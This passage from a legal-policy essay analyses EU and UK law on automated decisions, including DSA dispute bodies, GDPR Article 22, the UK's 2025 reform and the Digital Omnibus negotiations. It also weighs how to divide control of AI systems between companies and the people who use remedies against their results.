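The user has at least six months to complain, as does anyone who reported a post that the platform left up. The platform must handle complaints in a timely, diligent and non-arbitrary way, and reverse its decision without undue delay if the complaint gives it enough reason to. It may use software to help decide complaints, but it may not rely on software alone, and qualified staff must supervise.

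Article 21 then provides for a specialised outside reviewer, which the GDPR, the AI Act and the platform work rules do not. National regulators certify dispute settlement bodies, which must be independent of the platforms and have expertise in the subject. A body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. The platform pays the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses does not have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

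These bodies cannot bind the platform. They work because a platform must engage with them in good faith and because an independent finding against it is embarrassing. That may persuade a company that wants a good reputation with regulators, but not one that doesn't care. The user can still go to court. The DSA exempts most small platforms from both articles, so a local forum with five employees need not offer either route.

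An outside body would find lending decisions harder to review than content moderation decisions, because a bank's lending policy is usually confidential and leaves room for judgement. The body could still check whether the bank used the right facts and applied its own policy, and those checks would catch the error about the paid-off debt.

### What a review consists of

| | What triggers a review | Reviewer | Deadline | If the decision was wrong |
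|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | A solely automated decision with serious effects, under the contract or consent exception | A person at the controller | One month to report on the request, extendable by two | The controller should change it, on the most natural reading |
| Platform Work Directive | A significant decision that a system took or supported | The platform | Two weeks for a written reply | Correction, or compensation if that is impossible |
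| Consumer Credit Directive | A creditworthiness assessment involving automated processing | A person at the lender | None stated | The lender reconsiders, but need not lend |
| DSA, internal complaint | A decision on content or an account, whoever took it | The platform, with qualified staff supervising | "Timely" | Reversal without undue delay |
| DSA, outside body | The same decisions | A certified independent body | 90 days, or up to 180 | A non-binding decision |

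The deadlines roughly match what people can lose. A courier who cannot work needs an answer within days, but a two-week limit is at least tolerable. A borrower who wants to buy a car before starting a new job may need an answer just as quickly, so the Consumer Credit Directive's lack of a deadline is hard to defend.

The difference in remedies is easier to justify, because forcing a bank to lend would make it take on a risk it has judged too high. Lawmakers could still have required banks to explain in writing why they uphold a refusal, as the Platform Work Directive requires for a suspension.

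Broad triggers can also lead to disputes. If a right depends on whether a system "supported" a decision, a company may claim that its employee never looked at the output. That claim seems easier for a court to resolve than the question of whether the employee thought hard enough about the output, because access logs can show that somebody opened the file containing the score.

### The UK's reform

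The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

Article 22A puts the test of human involvement into the legislation itself. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, the extent to which the decision was reached through profiling. In the EU, lawyers have to piece together a similar test from guidelines and judgments.

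Article 22B allows significant automated decisions by default, whereas the EU GDPR prohibits them unless an exception applies. A British bank can let software refuse loans without showing that automation is necessary for a contract, that a law authorises it or that the applicant consented. Tight restrictions remain if the decision uses special categories of data, such as health data. A company also cannot use the "recognised legitimate interests" that the Act lists, such as preventing crime, as its lawful basis for processing data to automate a significant decision.

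In exchange, Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated. The controller must inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, or as a similarly significant effect. This could settle in a few months questions that took the EU's courts years. But a minister could also decide that a brief glance by an employee counts as meaningful involvement, and Parliament could only approve or reject the regulation.

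The British arrangement is better for individual applicants in one respect, because it gives them a right to a review whether or not the automated refusal was lawful. On paper, Article 22(3) gives applicants in the EU no such right if the refusal was unlawful. But a British regulator can no longer object that a company should not have automated an ordinary decision at all, an objection that was central to the Dutch case against Uber. Individual reviews are a poor replacement for that power if most people never ask for one.

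The reform does not close the main gap, because none of the safeguards in Article 22C applies if a British loan officer seriously weighs the score before refusing a loan. In December 2025, the Commission renewed its finding that the UK protects personal data adequately, so it evidently did not consider the new approach incompatible with EU standards.

### The Commission's proposal for Article 22

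The Commission had by then proposed changing Article 22 itself. Its proposal of 19 November 2025 is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package still under negotiation. A separate package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, is now law and postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties.

The current article begins with a person's right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission wanted it to begin instead by allowing such decisions only if they meet one of three conditions, which are the existing exceptions for contracts, laws and consent. The Commission also wanted to add that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could make it.

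The addition about necessity matters more. At present, a lender with a dozen applications a week would struggle to argue that automation is necessary, because an employee could read them. Under the Commission's text, the lender could argue that it must decide on each application before signing a contract, and that automating the decision can count as necessary even if an employee could make it.

Controllers would still be expected to compare some alternatives. The recital explaining the change says that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should choose the least intrusive. For example, if a bank has two equally accurate models and only one analyses customers' shopping, it should use the other, but it would not have to compare either model with a loan officer.

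Supporters say this makes the contract exception usable. A human could, in theory, take almost any decision, so a strict reading of "necessary" leaves the exception with little to cover. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls this change the Commission's most useful clarification of the article. He favors reform, and the International Center for Law & Economics, for which he speaks, had urged the Commission in March to go further in several other parts of the package. Supporters can also point out that people subject to decisions under the contract exception have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, so a broader exception gives that right to more people.

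Critics object to making automation easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argues that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also contrasts the proposal with the general ban in current law.

The criticism of the opening words seems overstated, because a rule that a decision may be automated "only where" a condition applies still forbids all other automated decisions. Dropping the word "right" could still do harm, because Article 79 of the GDPR lets people sue over infringements of their rights, and a company could argue that the new article no longer contains one. The critics' objection to the change on necessity is stronger, since that change would widen the exception most likely to cover lenders and employers.

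The data protection authorities took a position between the two sides in the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* of 10 February 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, they wanted the law to keep, in suitable wording, the prohibition in principle that the Court of Justice had found in Article 22. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* reports that they asked for clarifications to make the changes meaningful and legally sound, rather than rejecting them outright.

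### What it would mean at work

The European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to the trade union movement, examined the Commission's proposal by applying it to four past workplace cases. Applying it to the two platform cases that led to large fines is also instructive.

The Commission's text would keep the safeguards that Foodinho failed to give its riders, so the Italian authority's finding on that point would probably stand.

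The Uber decision is less secure, because under the Commission's text Uber could argue that suspending a driver suspected of fraud was necessary for its contract with that driver, and that it made no difference that an employee could have checked beforehand. Uber would still have to show that the suspension itself was necessary, which is harder when a driver has low ratings than when a driver appears to be stealing fares. It would also have had to inform drivers properly.

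In countries that have transposed it, the Platform Work Directive would now stop Uber from suspending drivers this way, because it allows only a human to take that decision. The proposed change to the GDPR therefore threatens platform workers less than it first appears to. It would matter more to an ordinary employee, such as a supermarket worker whose hours a program cuts, because no equivalent rule covers them.

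The Commission also proposed a change that would affect workers: treating a request for one's own data as abusive if the person makes it for purposes other than data protection. Drivers and applicants often want their data to challenge a decision. Contesting an automated refusal is a GDPR right, so a request for that purpose should not count as abusive, but an employer might call a request abusive if the worker wanted evidence for an unfair dismissal claim. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) said in their press release that having a purpose other than data protection should not define abuse.

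### What the member states changed

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, must agree on the final text. The Council has moved away from the Commission's version, though not consistently. In March 2026, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed a first compromise draft that had dropped the change to Article 22.

By 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) had brought back the article in rewritten form. This draft restored the "right not to be subject" to solely automated decisions, which Barczentewicz regards as preserving the prohibition from the SCHUFA judgment. It removed the sentence on necessity from the article but kept it in recital 38. The Council's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept that recital. Both drafts also kept the rights to human intervention,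 to express a view and to contest the decision.

A recital can guide how a court reads an article but cannot override it. If this arrangement became law, a bank could cite recital 38 to argue that it need not prove its staff were unable to make the decision. An applicant could answer that the article still contains the word "necessary" and that the legislature considered putting the looser rule in the article but chose not to. The bank would probably have the stronger argument, because the recital addresses this question directly and does not contradict the article's wording. The Council's compromise may therefore give lenders most of what the Commission intended, but with less legal certainty.

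Barczentewicz objects that the Council is handing the decision back to the regulators, because a revised Article 70 would have the European Data Protection Board issue guidelines on the criteria for Article 22 decisions. That objection is weak for Article 22, because the GDPR already gives the Board this task and the amendment mainly updates the paragraph number to match the reorganised article. His broader worry is stronger, since a vague recital leaves the authorities plenty of room to read "necessary" narrowly.

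The Council drafts also softened the rule on access requests. A controller could refuse a request as abusive if it could demonstrate an abusive intention, for instance when someone offers to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. A worker gathering evidence would face much less risk of refusal under this test than under the Commission's.

The May draft also affects self-employed platform workers. Some count as "business users" under a 2019 regulation on online platforms, and Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive leaves their complaints to that regulation. The Commission proposed repealing the regulation but keeping its complaint procedure until the directive and other laws that refer to the regulation had been amended. The Council of the EU removed that time limit and kept the procedure.

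### Where the negotiations stand

The member states' ambassadors failed to agree on a mandate on 7 October 2026 but adopted one on 21 October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The adopted text is Council document 14756/26. Negotiators were still amending the part on the GDPR in the weeks before the vote, so the Council's exact wording on Article 22 is in that document, not the May or June drafts. Automated decisions seem not to have been a main point of dispute. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the mandate's positions on personal data, AI training, cookies and cybersecurity reports but does not mention automated decisions.

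Talks between the two institutions can start only when Parliament has its own position, and it had none in late November. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party leads on the file for the industry committee, and Marina Kaljurand of the Socialists and Democrats leads for the civil liberties committee. Kaljurand has been openly sceptical of the package, while the privacy group noyb counted 248 amendments from Salla's party that it considered harmful to privacy. Parliament could therefore make the wording of Article 22 either more or less protective.

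In March, the heads of government called for agreement on all such simplification packages by the end of 2026. This one now looks set to miss that deadline, and the present Article 22 still applies.

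## Is it right to give control to one group and remedies to another?

Whatever wording the EU adopts for Article 22, providers and deployers will still control AI systems, and affected persons will have only remedies against the results. A reasonable defence of this division is that running a system and correcting a decision are different tasks. Some critics think the law relies too heavily on individuals to complain, while others think it makes too little use of what those individuals know.

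### Supervision and appeal

Public administration has long separated control from remedies. The manager of a benefits office sets the caseworkers' workload, checks samples of their decisions and can take someone off the job. A claimant can do none of this, but she can appeal against the decision on her own claim. The manager has to judge whether the office decides well in general, while the appeal body has to judge whether one decision was right, and someone can be good at one of these tasks but bad at the other.

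The defence is especially convincing for the power to stop a system. If any refused applicant could halt a bank's credit model, she could delay thousands of other people's loans, including many the model would have approved. Even a well-meaning applicant knows only her own file. A remedy limited to her own case protects her without giving her power over other people's cases.

However, the bank has a stake in the outcome too. It paid for the software, profits from quick decisions and would bear the cost of stopping the system. If having a stake disqualifies the applicant from holding the stop control, it should also count against the bank.

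A defender can reply, it seems correctly, that the bank has to answer to an authority for what the system does to everyone, whereas an applicant who stopped it would answer to nobody. This is a good reason not to give applicants the stop control, but it doesn't justify leaving the bank's control unchecked or denying applicants a remedy.

The comparison with public administration also counts against current law. The argument for separate roles holds only if the person affected has a remedy, but a loan applicant loses her right under Article 22 of the GDPR to contest the decision once an employee has seriously considered her score.

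### A duty that does not depend on complaints

Lazcoz and de Hert would put more weight on control. Writing in 2022, before the SCHUFA judgment and the Uber fine, they described Article 22 as an unenforceable "second-class right". Its predecessor in the 1995 directive had been easy to circumvent, and authorities had rarely enforced it. They proposed treating human intervention mainly as part of the controller's accountability, the GDPR principle that a controller must comply with data protection rules and be able to prove it.

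They found support for this in the documents that preceded the 1995 directive. In 1990 the Commission worried that powerful institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and deprive them of any influence over the decision. Two years later it also worried that decision-makers might give too much weight to seemingly objective software and abdicate their responsibility. A right to contest addresses the first problem, but the second exists whether or not anyone complains, so the controller has to deal with it unprompted.

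The main tool for this would be the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, even if a human takes part. A bank would have to record when its employees become involved, what they can change and whether their involvement makes a difference.

Lazcoz and de Hert argue that nobody can detect automation bias from a single decision. An employee who confirmed one refusal may have thought hard about it or not at all, but 5,000 of her decisions would reveal a pattern. If they showed that she contributed nothing, the bank would have to redesign the process. If it could not fix the problem, it would have to accept that its decisions were solely automated and therefore unlawful unless an exception applies.

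This approach also protects people who would never complain. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the researcher Reuben Binns, who pointed out that a successful challenge may take resources that some people lack, so a system that relies on challenges gives the most individual justice to those who are already well off. Such a system also leaves errors in people's favour uncorrected, because nobody contests a loan that the bank should have refused.

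An organisation can easily neglect a duty it owes to no one in particular. The bank writes the impact assessment itself, need not publish it, and must ask for affected people's views only "where appropriate". If it copies last year's paragraph on human review into this year's document, no applicant will notice, and an authority will notice only if it asks for the file. Levitina warns of "compliance washing", in which organisations put satisfying the rules ahead of protecting people.

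A right gives someone a reason to challenge a decision. The Uber fine began with complaints from 171 drivers, and no impact assessment seems to have prevented the suspensions. In *Binary Governance*, the American law professor Margot Kaminski says the GDPR combines individual rights with system-wide governance, and that the two sometimes support each other and sometimes conflict. She argues that individual rights can help make such a regime legitimate when it is not otherwise accountable to the public.

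Lazcoz and de Hert do not propose abolishing the right to contest, so this objection applies only to relying on accountability alone. Levitina suggests connecting accountability to the right to contest by requiring controllers to tell people, in every case, about automated decision-making and how far a human took part. If a bank had to tell each applicant "an employee reviewed your file", the applicant could test that statement.

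### Building systems to receive challenges

The opposite criticism is that the law treats affected persons only as people to protect, when they are also a source of information. The applicant knows that she paid off the debt and was in hospital when she missed two payments, but the bank's overseer, however well trained, does not.

Marco Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) argues that the law can protect such people properly only if the means to contest a decision are required at every stage of a system's life, which he calls "contestability by design". If a bank's software has no field for an applicant's answer and cannot recalculate her score without the disputed debt, her right to contest will depend on an employee's willingness to work around it.

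*Designing for Contestation* (2021) quotes Almada as saying that, at a bare minimum, users and third parties should be able to "effectively seek human intervention". He also wants people to be able to challenge design choices before a system makes any decisions. For example, if a software company chose last month's income as an input, a union of seasonal workers could point out that its members earn nothing in February.

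Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, likewise wants the right to contest to shape how organisations build their systems, and argues that it is more than a right to human intervention. A bank could let a rejected applicant speak to a person without giving her any effective way to dispute the reasons for the decision.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) focus on procedure. They argue that the United States should adopt an individual right to contest in addition to system-wide regulation, and they sort existing procedures along two scales. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes the first scale as running from rules, which fix details such as deadlines in advance, to standards, which leave the details to whoever applies them. The second runs from purely procedural rights to procedures tied to specific grounds for a challenge.

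Article 22(3) of the GDPR is close to a procedural standard, since it grants a right to contest but does not describe the process or the grounds. American law on billing errors, which Kaminski and Urban also examine, is much closer to a rule. A credit card customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must generally acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The customer can tell when the company is late, and the company knows what it has to do. But billing errors are fairly uniform, and the same detailed procedure would suit a rejected job application much less well.

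Better procedures might also lead more people to use their rights. *Designing for Contestation* describes a survey of platform users by Sarah Myers West, in which 245 had chosen not to appeal. Some did not know how to, and others did not expect a response. A link to the appeals process and a deadline for replies would help with these problems.

The obvious objection is cost. Pursuit, the University of Melbourne's magazine, warns that human review of algorithmic decisions could be too much work. Suppose a bank automatically refuses 100,000 loan applications a year, and each review takes an hour. If 5% of the applicants contest the refusal, the bank needs about three full-time reviewers. If half contest it, the bank needs about 30, and borrowers will probably pay for them through higher interest rates.

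Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, about AI in American government, answers that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. A bank also has some financial incentive to find such errors, because it earns no interest from reliable borrowers it turns away. But it would save less than a welfare office that might otherwise have to repay thousands of people after a court case.

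Easy procedures also invite strategic complaints. Applicants could learn which excuses work, and a claims company could send the same letter on behalf of 10,000 people. Under the online copyright procedures that Kaminski and Urban also study, some people have used takedown notices to remove lawful criticism. A bank can protect itself by asking for evidence, such as a receipt or a hospital letter, but this burdens honest applicants who have lost their papers.

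A more fundamental objection is that reviews may introduce errors. According to Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, research dating back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 suggests that adding human review to even a simple algorithmic tool tends to increase mistakes. A reviewer moved by a well-written letter may approve a loan for someone who then defaults and ends up deeper in debt.

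But Meehl described a case where a person should overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, an observer who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The paid-off debt is a fact of this kind. Meehl's work is a better argument against giving reviewers wide discretion than against letting applicants supply missing facts.

This suggests a fairly modest form of contestability by design. The bank asks the applicant for specific corrections, checks them and runs the model again. If removing the debt raises her score from 540 to 600, she passes the 580 threshold and nobody has to exercise much judgement. The hospital stay is harder to handle, because the model may have no way to use it.

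### Reviewers who work for the bank

Even under a well-designed procedure, the person who handles a challenge works for the organisation that made the decision, as does the overseer. This conflicts with an old legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause.

The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, describes how an organisation can influence its reviewers without openly instructing them. An organisation that has invested in an automated system may discourage reviewers from questioning it, limit how many decisions they can dispute, or make them worse off for disagreeing. Levitina adds that people must rely on the human decision-making the controller provides and have no influence over its quality.

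The usual reply, which has some merit, is that independent authorities and courts can correct a biased review. Internal review is quick and cheap, and most people would rather have an answer from the bank this week than a judgment in three years. Companies may also review decisions better if they expect outside scrutiny, especially since Uber lost in Amsterdam for failing to show what its reviewers had done.

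The reply is much weaker for the individual applicant. Authorities and courts mainly decide whether the bank broke the law, so a lawful but foolish refusal may never reach anyone independent. They also rely heavily on records the bank created. A reviewer who knows that hardly any refused applicants go to court has little reason to fear being overruled.

Internal review is easier to accept in Dutch benefits cases because the claimant can afterwards ask a judge to examine whether she was entitled to the money. A borrower refused a loan would need an outside body to turn to, similar to those that hear users' disputes with online platforms.

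Data protection officers, whom many organisations must appoint to monitor their compliance with the GDPR, offer a partial solution inside the bank. Levitina suggests that they could check the quality of human review. The GDPR forbids the bank to instruct them on how to do their job or to dismiss them for doing it, and they report directly to the highest level of management. They cannot decide loan applications themselves, because that would create a conflict of interest. They could examine a sample of contested refusals every month, but the bank could ignore their advice.

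The reviewer's independence matters more for some errors than for others. If the applicant has a receipt showing that she paid the debt, the reviewer has no reason to deny it. But the conflict of interest is serious when admitting one mistake would require the bank to correct thousands.

### Four kinds of error

Whether it works to give control to one group and remedies to another depends partly on what has gone wrong. One party may see an error that only another can correct, and the second party then has to be told about it.

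| Error | Who can notice it | Who can correct it | Does the law pass the information on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts about one person | Mostly the applicant | The bank or the credit agency | Partly, through the right to rectification |
| A pattern of bias | Anyone who can compare many decisions | The provider, or the bank by changing how it uses the system | From the bank to the provider, but not reliably from applicants |
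| A rule that does not fit the case | The applicant, and a reviewer who hears from her | Someone at the bank with discretion | Only if she has a right to be heard |
| A malfunction | The overseer or the provider | The provider, while the bank can stop the system | Between the companies and authorities, but not to refused applicants |

The law deals best with wrong facts. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a credit agency that corrects a debt record must tell every bank to which it disclosed the old one, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The correction can reach lenders that the applicant has never heard of. But the article covers only her own data. If the agency's records were wrong because one lender is always two months late in reporting repayments, Article 19 doesn't require anyone to look for that lender's other customers.

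**Patterns of bias.** An applicant who lives in the disadvantaged district sees only her own low score, which doesn't prove bias. Even if she goes to court, the remedies generally concern effects on specific individuals rather than on groups, according to Verfassungsblog. The overseer can find the pattern by comparing scores across districts, and Article 26 of the AI Act then requires the bank to inform the provider "where relevant". If the system has led to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, the bank must immediately report it to the provider and the authority as a "serious incident". This duty gives the bank a reason to keep describing the pattern as a statistical quirk.

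People outside the bank can sometimes assemble the evidence. *Binary Governance* notes that individual stories can put pressure on companies if the media or civil society groups collect them. Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, call for a group right to contest AI systems. Under such a right, a residents' association could challenge how the model treats the district without first finding a resident who would otherwise have got the loan. Consumer organisations in the EU can already do some of this through collective actions, but only for consumers.

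*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) explains why better monitoring cannot remove these errors. Many data-based rules are possible for any decision, and each makes mistakes about different people. The decision-maker usually cannot tell in advance who those people are, or it would already have corrected the rule for them. Somebody therefore has to listen to the applicant who was in hospital, and the bank can approve her loan without changing the model.

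A case that looks like an exception can also turn out to be common. If 30 seasonal workers successfully contest refusals in one winter, the model probably handles irregular income badly, and the provider should know.

**Malfunctions.** Suppose a software update makes the model read every blank field as a zero, and scores collapse. Each applicant sees only a disappointing result, but the overseer sees refusals triple and can stop the system. The AI Act's oversight rules work best in this situation. A provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must correct it and inform the deployers. The argument for giving control to the companies is very strong for this kind of error.

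### From complaints to monitoring

The biggest weakness in the division may be that the two sides don't have to share what they learn. Suppose 40 people from one district contest their loan refusals in a month. The bank could review each case properly, and even approve half of the loans, without ever telling the overseer that the cases came from the same district.

The AI Act allows this information to be collected but does not clearly require anyone to pass it on. Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the data a provider uses to monitor its system include data that "may be provided by deployers", which could certainly include complaints. But no provision expressly requires a bank to send contested refusals to its overseer or report them to the provider.

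An applicant could try to contact the provider directly. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have procedures for communicating with customers and "other interested parties", which could include her. However, the bank's notice that it uses AI does not have to name the provider, so she may not know whom to contact.

A standard monitoring plan for all providers could have included a section on complaints. The Commission's 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI removed the requirement for a standard plan, a change that a Council of the EU document describes as offering more flexibility. A provider can still ask its customers for complaint figures, but a customer such as a bank may be reluctant to share them.

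Banks already do something similar for other purposes. In their guidelines, the EU's financial supervisors expect banks to analyse complaints for common causes and correct recurring problems. A bank's complaints department might therefore discover the problem in the district before the overseer does. The remaining step is to make sure the department tells her and she tells the software company.

Lazcoz and de Hert propose part of this link. They suggest that controllers who find out whether human intervention is meaningful could share their findings with the provider, which could then judge whether people can oversee its system in practice. Controllers could share the results of challenges in the same way. For each contested refusal, the bank would record the reason, the model version and the outcome. It would send the totals to the overseer every month and share them with the provider without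 names. If 25 of 40 successful challenges involved debts reported by the same lender, the bank would know to examine that lender's data before anyone retrained the model.

However, complaints are a skewed sample. They come disproportionately from people confident enough to complain, and never from people the bank wrongly approved. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* warns that when systems learn from people's corrections, biases in those corrections can make discrimination worse. A model retrained only on successful challenges might become more generous to well-educated applicants and no fairer to anyone else. It would be safer to use complaints as a reason to investigate, and to compare them with a random sample of uncontested decisions.

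The Platform Work Directive comes closest to combining control and remedies, since it gives workers a right to a review and involves their representatives in evaluating the system. The AI Act has no equivalent for borrowers.

Applicants also need to learn about the faults that the overseer finds. If the bank discovers on Wednesday that Tuesday's update produced false scores, the AI Act requires the companies to deal with the fault, but it doesn't expressly require them to tell the 600 people whom the bank refused in the meantime. The GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate data, which arguably covers those scores, but correcting a stored score does not reopen a refusal. The bank knows who these people are, and its logs show which version of the model scored them. It could rescore all 600 applications in minutes and write to everyone whose result changed.
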